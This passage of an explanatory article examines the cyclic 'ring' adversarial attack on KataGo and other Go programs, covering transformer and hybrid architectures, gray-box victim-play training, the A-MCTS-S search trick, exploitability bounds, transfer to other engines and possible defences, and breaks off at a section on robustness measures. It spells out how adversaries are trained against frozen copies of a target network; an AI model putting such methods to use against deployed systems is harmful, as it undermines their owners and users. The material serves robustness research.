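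Later research has not settled the matter. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, reads ladders, which are zigzag chases across the board, and suggests the ring attack as a particularly interesting next subject. One commenter there recommended starting with eyes, since a network only needs to count them up to two and their presence is more clear-cut. Haoxing Du, who worked on Leela Zero's network, said in the discussion where Wu set out his theory that a rough explanation of the attack would probably not be hard to find. But she mentioned that a group of researchers who had looked at a problem related to liberty counting had made little progress.

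The closest work from 2026 is on other games or other kinds of player. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) identifies interpretable features inside a strong chess network and tests them by intervening on them. The Go channels have not yet been tested this way.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tests how well a language model that plays Go recognizes moves that give atari, meaning they leave an enemy group with exactly one liberty. The test used 1,000 pairs of positions in which a move gives atari in one position but not in the other. The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs, and in 58.1% it classified the move as atari in both. It was also less accurate with larger groups. This resembles Wu's picture of a rule that relies on local appearance, but the model is a different kind of system from KataGo, so the results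 don't show how KataGo works internally. No published study appears to have traced how a Go network counts liberties.

### A Go program without convolutions

The pseudonymous writer gwern also suspected convolution, pointing out in a 2023 discussion of the attack that all the programs known to be vulnerable used it. If the architecture kept a network from recognizing rings, gwern argued, training against one version of the attack would only move the weakness somewhere else.

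The attackers had already tried convolutional networks with larger kernels, which take in a patch wider than three by three at each step, but the problem did not improve. They considered this weak evidence, because these networks may still favour local rules. The networks had also learned from KataGo's old games instead of generating their own.

A vision transformer is a more radical change. It divides the board into small patches and uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each patch draw directly on any other patch in every layer, however far away. Information does not have to be relayed from neighbour to neighbour, so if relaying causes the error, the error should disappear. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

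Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's inputs and output layers but replaced everything between them with a transformer that used patches of two by two points. They began with four layers and moved to eight and then sixteen as progress slowed. Each larger network first trained on the smaller ones' games and then on its own. All the training games were therefore played by transformers, so the program could not have picked up habits from KataGo's games. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a single V100 graphics processor, compared with more than 15,000 for KataGo.

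The resulting player was strong, though much weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. Its estimated rating at 32,768 visits a move was 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. At 65,536 visits its estimated rating was 3,974, and it climbed to ninth place on the KGS server, ahead of several KataGo bots. It also played three games against professionals, which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes move by move.

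The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, after misplaying the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier programs. KataGo trains on specially prepared positions to handle that opening, but the transformer had no such training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, which the transformer won by 4 points. Three games are too few to measure the transformer's strength precisely, but together with its rating and its results on KGS, they make it hard to argue that it is weak.

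The attackers trained their original cyclic adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits by capturing rings. Before this training, the adversary had never trained against a transformer, and it won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. That rate is low, but this adversary loses to beginners. Its sample wins on the project's website are by 86.5 to 130.5 points, the kind of score that follows the capture of a huge group. Pelrine also trapped a ring by hand against the transformer at 65,536 visits, and the transformer resigned after 244 moves.

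The additional training for the attack used almost three quarters as much computing as training the transformer itself, and it started from an adversary that had already taken more than 2,200 GPU-days to train. That is a poor result for the attackers in terms of computing, but it is enough to show that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks, because a network with a transformer body made the same kind of mistake.

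The transformer was also vulnerable on small boards, where the rings are shorter. The adversary beat it on 13 by 13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged at 512 visits. KataGo had lost to the original adversary on boards of 12 by 12 and larger, so the transformer gained little from the smaller board. These results count against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to follow a long ring, even with attention. Tseng and colleagues still allow that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, might fix the weakness.

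They also trained a ten-block convolutional network under the same self-play settings for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so the weakness it exploited is not specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more vulnerable as they grew stronger. The vulnerability fell each time the team switched to a larger transformer, because the new network started from random weights, but it rose again quickly as the new network trained on the smaller one's games. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so attention may help slightly.

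After these results, gwern wrote that the guess about convolutions looked wrong. But the attack on the transformer looked different, with crowded boards and small groups inside the rings, and gwern wondered whether the original attack had been convolutional in some sense. Wu replied that people should not put much weight on the particular form an adversary settles on. Ring fights vary in the size of the ring, its eyes, its liberties, the condition of the group inside and much else, and training does not push an adversary to keep searching once it has found one combination that works. The convolutional comparison network also lost to the attack developed against the transformer, which supports Wu's point.

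### Mixing convolution with attention

Attention did more to help when researchers combined it with convolution. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, interleaved convolutional and transformer blocks in a design they call ResTNet. (This Wu is Ti-Rong Wu of Academia Sinica in Taiwan, not KataGo's creator.)

They first compared arrangements of six blocks on the 9 by 9 board, using networks trained by self-play and four KataGo networks as opponents. The network with six transformer blocks won 39.85% of games, and the one with six convolutional blocks won 54.6%. The best arrangement won 60.8%. It had two convolutional blocks and one transformer block, with that sequence repeated once. This fits Tseng and colleagues' finding that a pure transformer learns Go more slowly than a convolutional network.

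For the 19 by 19 board, Ju and colleagues compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with a hybrid of seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. To reduce computation, they trained both on a million Tygem server games between strong human players. They then tested both on 24 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo, each containing a ring.

| Test | Ten convolutional blocks | Hybrid |
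|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting who ends up owning the points | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Adversary's success rate from positions with a ring | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Correct predictions of whether a ladder works | 59.15% | 80.01% |

In the ownership test, each network predicted the final owner of a point on a scale from 1 for Black to −1 for White, and the error is the average squared difference from the true answer. A completely confident wrong answer scores 4, and a network that answered 0 (undecided) for every point would score 1. The convolutional network did worse than that on average, which means it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid's score of 1.07 is a large improvement, but it is only about the same as answering 0 for every point.

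In the playing test, each network played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 ring positions, or 720 games per network. The adversary succeeded about a third as often against the hybrid as against the convolutional network. Both networks trained on the same games for the same number of steps, so the difference probably comes from the architecture. The ladder result supports this explanation, since a ladder also depends on stones far apart on the board.

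But this adversary had trained only against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train it further against the hybrid. Further training against the pure transformer raised an adversary's win rate from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer searched far more in the second case. The hybrid's 23.91% is therefore better understood as a minimum for what an attacker can achieve from these positions. These tests don't show whether the hybrid is much harder to beat or only harder to beat with an attack designed for another program.

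The convolutional network, at 70.44%, had learned from human games and had never played itself, so neither KataGo's training games nor self-play is necessary for a network to misjudge rings.

The question has become more practical since Wu and KataGo's other contributors released transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, says the new networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These improvements are not evidence that the networks judge rings correctly, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the ring attack as its general play improved.

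### The part of the theory that survives

The transformer experiment shows that the weakness does not require a convolutional network, though the hybrid's results suggest that convolution makes some difference. The experiment is also consistent with Wu's account of how KataGo counts. KataGo's network may well inflate liberty counts by passing totals around a ring, while a transformer makes the same misjudgment through a different mechanism.

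Attention might fail to solve the problem. It gives a patch direct access to distant stones, but the network still has to work out which of those stones belong to the same group. That depends on the chain of stones between them, and on joints where the stones don't touch. A transformer can therefore also benefit from a shortcut that gives the right answer in nearly every ordinary game. The double counting in the toy case is one possible shortcut.

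Wu's more recent explanation, from 2024, does not depend on convolution. Large groups can fight in an enormous number of ways. Self-play explores the ordinary fights reasonably well, but rings are too rare for a network to learn them from its own games, and too little of what it learns about ordinary fights carries over to them. On this account, the weakness comes from how the networks generalise from scarce data, a problem that is not specific to one architecture.

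KataGo's response to retraining supports this account. Wu reported that after KataGo began playing a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months. The network was still convolutional, and if convolution made it incapable of judging rings, a small change in its training games could not have had that effect.

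## Did the attackers win only because they could practise on a copy?

Critics can also call the ring attack narrow because the attackers trained for about a million games against a private copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. No human player gets to prepare that way, and most human opponents would adapt. The copy mattered a great deal for finding the exploit but matters much less for using it, and it does not explain why a superhuman program had a weakness that novices avoid.

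### Three levels of access

Security researchers usually sort attacks on a neural network by how much of it the attacker can see.

| Level | What the attacker can do | Example in Go |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Read the weights, and so copy the network or calculate how each input affects its output | Downloading KataGo's published network |
| Gray-box | Run the network on any position and read its output, but not see the weights | Running a commercial program at home |
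| Black-box | Play against the program and watch its moves | Playing a bot on a Go server |

KataGo's weights are public, but Wang and colleagues limited themselves to gray-box access, so their method also applies to programs that people can run but not inspect. They call this assumption conservative in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, because anyone can show a position to a publicly available Go program and get a move.

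The attackers had two further advantages that the label "gray-box" does not cover. Their victim's policy was fixed, so it did not learn from its losses. KataGo's developers also publish the network's entire training history, so the attackers could start against weaker versions and work up to the strongest.

During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Other researchers have given the attacker much more power. Li-Cheng Lan and others showed in 2022 that adding two chosen moves to the board could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can choose the opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

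### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, a program learns from both sides of its own games. The attackers instead used what they call victim-play, in which the adversary plays a frozen KataGo and learns only from the positions where it is the adversary's turn. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's network started from random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would have required white-box access and might have produced a slightly better Go player instead of an exploit. The network was also small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, and it needed about one forty-eighth as much computation to evaluate a position.

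A network with random weights loses practically every game to a strong opponent, so it learns almost nothing from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method helps because it also trains the network to predict other things, such as which player will own each point at the end, and the network can learn these even from games it loses.

The adversary also got help from a curriculum of 28 opponents, all with the protection against early passing. The first was an early KataGo network with only 6 blocks and no search. When the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later version. After 11 networks without search, it faced the strongest one with 2 visits a move, and the number of visits then doubled in stages up to 131,072. At each stage with search, it had to win 75% of its games before the search increased.

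Gleave later recalled that after the team blocked the pass attack, they doubted their method could beat the protected KataGo and considered cancelling the run. They let it continue because they had idle graphics processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped.

### What the search takes from KataGo

The adversary also used its access to KataGo while choosing its moves. An ordinary tree search uses the program's own network to predict both players, and on the opponent's turns it favours replies that are bad for the program. This works well against a strong opponent, but it makes traps look worthless.

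Suppose a trap wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends, and KataGo's network gives the defence a probability of 5%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an ordinary search that finds the defence will settle on it and value the trap at close to −1. The attackers' search samples KataGo's reply from KataGo's move probabilities, so it follows the defence only about 5% of the time and values the trap at about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

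Wang and colleagues call this method A-MCTS-S, short for adversarial Monte Carlo tree search with sampling. It uses KataGo only to get likely moves. The estimates of who is winning come from the adversary's own network, or from the result when a simulated game ends.

A-MCTS-S models KataGo as though it never searched, even though search is what makes KataGo superhuman. The adversary still won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, probably partly because it had trained against a KataGo that did search, so its estimates already reflected what such an opponent misses.

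A-MCTS-R, the slower variant, simulates KataGo's full search, which multiplies the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits. An older version of the cyclic adversary won every test game with A-MCTS-R and fewer without it. For the finished adversary, A-MCTS-R made no difference against KataGo at up to 128 visits, and testing it at much higher visit counts would have taken too much computation.

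Better modelling seems to help against very deep search. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, an adversary using a close variant of A-MCTS-S lost nine. Pelrine found that the adversary had reached a winning position in five of those nine and then blundered. The team replayed the five positions with A-MCTS-R. With 10 simulated KataGo visits, the adversary found the right move in two of them. Solving a third took 100 visits, and solving all five took 100,000.

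### Finding the exploit and using it

Training the strongest cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor (GPU), or roughly six years. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used at most 14% as much computing. Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the figure to about 10%.

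A weaker adversary took much less compute to train. After 164 GPU-days, an early version could already beat KataGo playing without search. The adversary's win rate against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits rose as follows.

| Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

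The last thousand GPU-days therefore added little in these games, though they prepared the adversary for opponents that searched more deeply. Those late stages took a lot of computation because KataGo had to search at length for every move it played in training. The adversary played 1.01 million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played.

An attacker who repeated KataGo's training would expect to win half the games, since the two players would be equally strong. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker with white-box access could match this without any training by copying the network. A win rate above 90%, reached with a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, is therefore far higher than an attacker could get by building another KataGo.

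Using the exploit takes much less computation than finding it. The adversary searches 600 positions per move and does no better with more. For about half of those positions, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so each move needs around 300 evaluations from the copy. KataGo searching ten million positions per move does more than 30,000 times as many evaluations, and it still lost 72% of its games against the adversary.

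The learned adversary still uses a copy of KataGo's network while it plays. Tseng and colleagues later trained another adversary against a version of KataGo that had been repeatedly attacked and repaired. It won 13% of its games without any search, and so without using a copy during play. People who have learned the ring attack don't need a copy either, and the learned adversary has won a few games against programs it had never played before.

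### Exploitability by formula

Exploitability separates the question of how weak a player is from the question of how anyone found out. Let u(σ, π) be the average payoff to player σ against a fixed player π, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. The exploitability of π is

E(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where v, the value of the game, is the average payoff when both sides play perfectly. It is 0 if the players alternate colours.

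On this scale, the cyclic adversary's 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least

0.973 × 1 + 0.027 × (−1) − 0 = 0.946

or about 0.95 out of a possible 1. Allowing for chance in a sample of 1,000 games, the bound is still above 0.9.

The formula does not depend on how the attacker found σ. Access to a copy helps an attacker approach the maximum but does not change it, so KataGo was just as exploitable before anyone trained against it.

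A high exploitability doesn't by itself show that KataGo is unusually fragile. Imagine a strong but imperfect player who always makes the same move in the same position. Some sequence of moves almost certainly beats this player, and an opponent who knew it could replay it and win every time, so the player's exploitability would also be close to 1. The same might be true of a fixed copy of any human champion. It matters more how hard the winning strategy is to find and what it looks like.

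The ring attack wins consistently without repeating specific sequences of moves, as the team stressed in the discussion where Wu set out his theory of liberty counting. Earlier tricks against strong programs often relied on finding a game the program had lost and repeating its key moves.

### A simulator of Magnus Carlsen

In the same discussion, a commenter imagined someone who had a perfect simulator of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, queried it millions of times while training a chess program, and used what the program found to beat him. The commenter thought it would be "pretty borderline" to say that this person had beaten Carlsen. They also thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten KataGo when the strategy came from a training run that used 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's own.

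This is a strong objection, because every imperfect player has weaknesses and nobody has ever tested a human against an opponent with unlimited practice on an exact copy of them. If Magnus Carlsen would also lose to such an opponent, the Go results may only show what happens to any player who is frozen, copied and studied for a million games. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who generally found the results worrying, agreed that unlimited search over a fixed victim was "one of the most powerful attack settings". But gwern also noted that the exploit was very hard to find even with that advantage, whereas finding an attack on an ordinary image classifier often takes seconds.

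One commenter replied that preparing with a computer is normal in chess. Another said they would certainly study Carlsen's games with a computer before playing him and use any stunning refutation it found. A third expected that if Carlsen kept playing an opening with such a refutation, he would have an answer ready and would not reveal it in public games. KataGo had no such answer and kept losing in the same way.

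The comparison also leaves out what kind of positions the attacker finds. A computer preparing against Carlsen would probably find positions that are hard for any human to play, but the exploit against KataGo works in positions that are easy for people. Tseng and colleagues base a test on this difference, which they call human robustness. In the test, an observer who knows everything about the game can let a person of ordinary skill choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if that person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result than the program does alone.

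KataGo fails where, according to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who took over at the right moment would escape virtually every time, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring fell. Being asked to step in does give the amateur a hint that something important is happening. But the novices who beat the cyclic adversary had no such hint, since they played their whole games alone.

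KataGo has been observed making mistakes that an ordinary club player would avoid. Someone who studied a copy of Carlsen for a million games might find that he does too, but there is no evidence of this, and it would be surprising. The attackers did have exceptional access, and people should hesitate to credit a human with discovering the ring attack. But that doesn't show that KataGo's weakness is the ordinary kind that every strong player has.

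The objection is stronger when it concerns adaptation. In the Reddit discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Gleave said the more compelling criticism was that his team had trained against a frozen victim, since many real systems might learn from being exploited. Carlsen would presumably avoid a trap after falling into it once or twice. KataGo lost to the same attack in 973 of 1,000 games because it does not learn from one game to the next.

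That limits how often an attacker could use an exploit against an opponent that learns, though even one loss can be serious if the stakes are high. KataGo, as people use it, does not learn between games. Wang and colleagues note that human players on Go servers can play the same bot many times and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same, so ordinary users already have the attackers' advantage, though they practise more slowly.

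### Three years in public

KataGo has been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have played against it and used it to analyse their games. Everyone who downloaded it had at least as much access as the attackers. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. A former server moderator described a cheater who provoked a bot into passing early, which suggests that a few people knew of something like the pass attack, but there is no similar story about rings.

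If having a copy had been enough, someone would probably have found the ring attack in those three years. Finding it also took a training method aimed at this one opponent, a lot of computing power and people who wanted KataGo to lose. Most users wanted good moves from it and had little reason to spend weeks playing badly in the hope of provoking a blunder.

This silence does not show how hard the weakness was to find. One participant in the 2023 discussion thought that human players could have found it unaided. They estimated that a hundred good players testing a thousand ideas for exploits would have succeeded within ten weeks, because one of those ideas would have been that the program miscounts the liberties of a ring. Gwern thought that unaided discovery was fairly unlikely. People tend to look for faults in the same places, and automated testing regularly finds errors in old software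 that human reviewers have missed for decades.

The ten-week estimate may be optimistic because it was made after the answer was known. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are so rare in normal games that players would seldom have found the problem by accident. Gwern's view fits the record better, but we can't tell how a determined human effort would have gone, because nobody is known to have made one.

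Three years of heavy use by strong players had not revealed a fault that loses the game outright. A long public record without known exploits is therefore weak evidence that a program has none, especially if its users are not trying to break it.

### Opponents that notice and change

The attackers' advantage would shrink against a program that its owner runs on a server and does not release. The cyclic adversary's account on KGS played just over 2,300 games in a month. At that rate, the million games it needed for training would take more than 36 years. An attacker could open many accounts, but then the owner would be more likely to notice.

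The attacker would also have no samples from the victim's network. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could instead train a separate network on the victim's games to predict its moves. Other researchers have made this work in simpler settings, using tens of millions of time steps, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to need even more.

Tseng and colleagues propose two kinds of defence that depend on this difference. A stateful defence records past queries and looks for signs that someone is searching for an attack. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed one in 2020 for image classifiers, where attackers typically send long series of nearly identical pictures. In Go, an obvious warning sign would be a beginner's account suddenly beating a superhuman bot. An online defence updates the victim while the attacker is still learning.

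Even routine updates to the target would make a learned adversary less effective. The pass adversary won almost every game against the KataGo network it had trained on last, but during the same training its win rate against a much earlier and weaker network fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses. An attacker whose target changed every week might have to keep retraining to maintain its win rate.

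In the Reddit discussion in 2022, before anyone had tried to repair KataGo by retraining, Wu asked whether more training on the problem positions would make the network broadly safe, or protect it so narrowly that a slightly updated adversary would win again. Newly trained adversaries have since beaten every repair that the KataGo project and the attackers have tried, though some repairs increased the computation needed for the attack.

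Keeping the current version private is a weaker protection if the owner has released an earlier one. Tseng and colleagues tested a similar situation. They took an adversary that could only just beat the public KataGo without search and trained it against a version that had been through nine rounds of attack and repair, skipping the eight versions in between. The adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

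If people can download a program, neither kind of defence can stop attackers from practising on it. They play the million games on their own computers, against a copy that sends no record to its developers and never receives an update.

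## Is the weakness confined to KataGo?

The commenter who compared the ring attack to beating a simulator of Magnus Carlsen also doubted that it worked on any other program, noting how poorly the adversary did against Leela Zero. The commenter called the result "more one particular AI having issues" than a fact about Go in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the 2023 LessWrong discussion where Wu set out his theory of liberty counting. The win rates seem to support this view. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97.3% of games won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

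But the adversary had never trained against either program. Both misjudge large rings of stones much as KataGo does, and people who have learned the attack have beaten at least four engines besides KataGo.

### Thirteen wins in 274 games

Wang and colleagues ran ELF and Leela Zero with their final networks and a great deal of search. ELF used 80,000 rollouts (simulated lines of play) per move, the same number an older, weaker ELF network used when it beat four top professionals 20–0. Leela Zero had no time limit and up to 40,000 visits. Both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the number it needs for superhuman play.

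| Opponent | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Range compatible with the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3% to 12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1% to 8% |

The two ranges overlap, so these games don't show that ELF resists the attack better than Leela Zero.

The adversary also still modelled its opponent as KataGo when it played Leela Zero and ELF, because connecting its search to a different program would have taken a lot of extra engineering. It therefore planned for the wrong reply whenever one of those programs preferred a different move from KataGo's. Tony Wang, who answered the commenter for the team, was not sure that an accurate model would have helped.

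He also said that the adversary won by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo. The project page *Transfer* reports two wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 points in 625 moves and by 367.5 points in 778 moves. The board has 361 points and komi is 6.5, so these are the largest possible winning margins for Black and White respectively. The team had switched off resignation, and Leela Zero played on until the adversary owned the whole board.

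### What a 3.5% win rate is worth

Tony Wang argued that even 3.5% is far too high for such a weak player. His argument uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If a player wins a share p of the games, the opponent is ahead by

D = 400 · log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.035, the rating gap is 400 · log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035), or about 576 points. The top-ranked human had 3,828 points at the time, so a person who won 3.5% of games against that player would have about 3,250 points and rank among the best 250 in the world. Wang reasoned that because ELF is stronger than any human, a player with the same win rate against ELF should be at least as strong as a top professional. But the adversary had lost to Wang, a novice.

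The team's paper estimates ELF's rating at 4,395 or more with this much search. That would put the adversary at about 3,820, almost level with the paper's figure of 3,845 for the best human. The adversary's rating is a loose estimate because, with only five wins, the gap between it and ELF could be anything from about 420 to 770 points.

A bigger problem is that Elo uses one number to predict a player's results against everyone, and no single number does that for the adversary. Its record against KataGo at 4,096 visits would give it a rating above 5,100, its record against ELF about 3,820, and its games against people on KGS a beginner's rank. The ELF games therefore don't show that it plays at professional level in any useful sense.

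Ratings give a better estimate of how often an ordinary beginner would beat ELF. GNU Go, an older program ranked around 10 or 11 kyu on KGS, is well above the adversary's 17 kyu. By the paper's figures, GNU Go is about 2,070 Elo points below Lee Sedol, which corresponds to roughly one win in 150,000 games, and ELF is probably stronger than Lee was. Elo predictions are rough across such a wide gap, but no reasonable correction would raise this one to the adversary's 5 wins in 142 games, so the adversary must be winning for some reason other than general skill.

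*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that the best humans would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. ELF's 20 straight wins against professionals are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, and the paper's ratings are compatible with the best human winning up to about 4% of games against ELF. A champion might therefore win as often as the adversary did, but the adversary's wins are a sign of a flaw because it plays at a beginner's strength.

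The result is also weak evidence about how exploitable ELF is, since an attacker could win half the games just by playing a copy of ELF.

### How a shared weakness can produce a low win rate

Gwern asked why the transfer rate was so close to zero without being zero. Wu answered that the programs all badly misjudge the final positions in the same way but choose different moves on the way there. For most of the game the adversary is losing badly, and its opponent usually has many moves that would win about equally well, some of which happen to ruin the trap. KataGo tends not to play those moves, and the adversary learned this over a million games. Another program may play one without detecting the trap.

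Suppose, for illustration, that a game has 30 moments at which the opponent might spoil the trap by accident. If KataGo does so 0.1% of the time at each moment, the trap survives in 0.999³⁰, or 97%, of games. If another program does so 10% of the time, the trap survives in 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The second program is no better at evaluating rings than KataGo, but it spoils the trap more often because it plays more moves that the adversary never learned to expect.

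Wu thought that training had encouraged the adversary to specialize against KataGo. It learned to leave open the ways out that KataGo would not take, which does no harm against KataGo, rather than a careful method that leaves any opponent few ways out. Even after reaching a winning position, it often blunders and has to regain it, because KataGo seldom punishes these mistakes.

An adversary can also do better against the version of KataGo it trained on than against a weaker version. The original adversary won very few games against the transformer before training against it. A low win rate by an adversary that hasn't trained against a program is therefore poor evidence that the program evaluates rings well.

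Wu expected that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF would also win consistently. Wang and colleagues did not train one, so this is untested.

### Positions set up by hand

A direct test of Wu's explanation is to show each program a finished ring, without the long sequence of moves that builds it. Wu did this with Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero's training method. He reported in the LessWrong discussion that all three massively misjudged the rings, as KataGo did, in both their move probabilities and their estimates of who would win.

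This is the best evidence that the low win rates come from the moves leading up to the trap, because it skips those moves. Wu gave no figures, though, and he looked at the networks' predictions, which a search can sometimes correct. A misjudged position is also weaker evidence than a lost game, because an opponent still has to reach that position from an empty board.

That caution applies especially to two closed-source Chinese programs, Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed both misjudging ring positions that KataGo also got wrong. Tony Wang cited it in his reply but noted that it did not prove anyone could win a whole game that way. People have since done so against FineArt, but the evidence for Golaxy seems to stop at the test positions. Tseng and colleagues and the project page *Vision transformer* both list Golaxy among the programs vulnerable to the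 attack, but neither gives a game, and the paper's reference is to Golaxy's own website.

### The attack played by people

If Wu is right, a person who understands the trap should do better against unfamiliar programs than an adversary that has memorised KataGo's habits. Kellin Pelrine's games support this. He studied the adversary's game records, then played without a computer's help.

Pelrine's longest series was on KGS against JBXKata005, a modified KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He won 14 of 15 games. *Human games* reports that he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

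Pelrine then played handicap games against JBXKata005, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. He gave the bot three, five and nine stones in separate tests and won each time. Wang and colleagues expect that a human professional given nine stones would beat any opponent virtually every time.

The nine-stone game was harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's ring, but his wall was full of holes, and the bot could easily have saved itself or captured important stones. It did neither, lost the ring, and resigned after move 227. A Bilibili user also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

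JBXKata005 is still a version of KataGo. Against Leela Zero, Pelrine won six of nine games at 4,096 visits, while the learned adversary won 8 of 132 at up to 40,000 visits. The comparison is unequal because the amount of search differed, and with only nine games, Pelrine's true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Even 30% is well above the adversary's 6%.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits each, far more search than either needs to beat professionals. The KataGo network in that game was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against.

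In the Leela Zero game, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 61. At move 95 he could have connected his stones safely but chose a riskier move that helped surround the ring. The wall was complete by move 156, but Leela Zero could still have escaped by capturing one of the groups that formed it. It did not respond to the threat, lost the ring and resigned at move 199.

Wu noticed the same difference in style among other people who used the exploit. They were usually less reliable than the adversary at setting up the ring because they had practised much less against any one bot. But once they had a winning position, they almost always closed off every escape, including those KataGo would have overlooked.

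Other players have used the attack against ELF, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, another open-source engine. Wang and colleagues list these results without totals, so we know that the attack can work on each program but not how often it does.

| Engine | Learned adversary, without retraining | Full games by people | Positions set up by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 wins in 132 | Wins by Pelrine and others | Misjudged |
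| ELF OpenGo | 5 wins in 142 | Wins by others | Misjudged |
| FineArt | No games reported | Wins by others | Misjudged |
| Sai | No games reported | Wins by others | No test reported |
| MiniGo | No games reported | No games reported | Misjudged |
| Golaxy | No games reported | No games reported | Misjudged |

The commenter who had blamed one engine withdrew the objection after Tony Wang replied, citing Pelrine's win against Leela Zero and the positions in the Bilibili video. They now thought nearly all the top Go programs shared the weakness. They also said they should have remembered before posting that attacks on image classifiers often transfer from one network to another.

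The wins against FineArt also weaken the objection that an attacker needs access to the target's network. FineArt's network is private, but people could learn the attack from games against KataGo, whose network is public. Gleave's team concludes that an attacker only needs to run a program similar enough to the target.

### Similar programs with similar training

The six engines in the table are not independent evidence. Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo set out to reproduce DeepMind's self-play training method, and Sai is a modified version of Leela Zero. Tseng and colleagues think that FineArt and Golaxy probably follow the same design, though their developers have not published the details. The transformer shared the training method too. Transfer between these programs rules out an accident in KataGo's code or training run, but it can't separate the effects of the features they share.

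DeepMind's AlphaZero was also exploitable, though perhaps in a different way. Finbarr Timbers and others trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that this copy, at 800 visits, was between a top-300 professional and slightly better than any human. Gleave believed the exploit was not the ring attack, because a final position in an early version of Timbers's paper did not look like the result of capturing a large ring. Gwern thought the description in that version sounded more like the pass attack. The result is evidence that AlphaZero had a weakness, but not that it misjudged rings.

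Nobody appears to have tried the ring attack in full games against a strong Go program that learned by a substantially different method. The closest test used a convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games. The network also misjudged rings, but the test games started from positions that already contained one, so the adversary did not have to build it.

People also learn Go differently from these programs, and even novices have beaten the adversary. But people differ from the programs in so many other ways that these wins don't show which difference protects them.

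## Can the weakness be trained away?

If KataGo misjudges rings only because its training games contained too few of them, its developers should be able to fix the weakness by adding more, and the fix should hold even after an attacker retrains. One hand-written rule ended the pass attack, which gave some reason for optimism, but the ring attack has been much harder to stop.

Tseng and colleagues chose to study defences in Go because the game seems to favour the defender. KataGo is already far stronger than any person, and an opponent can only play legal moves against it. A perfect player would be both the strongest possible and impossible to exploit, so playing well does not inherently conflict with being safe. The defenders also knew exactly what the attack looked like, and a person can easily tell a novice how to stop it.

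### Three measures of robustness

A program can beat one adversary and still lose to the next, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three measures that do not depend on a particular opponent.

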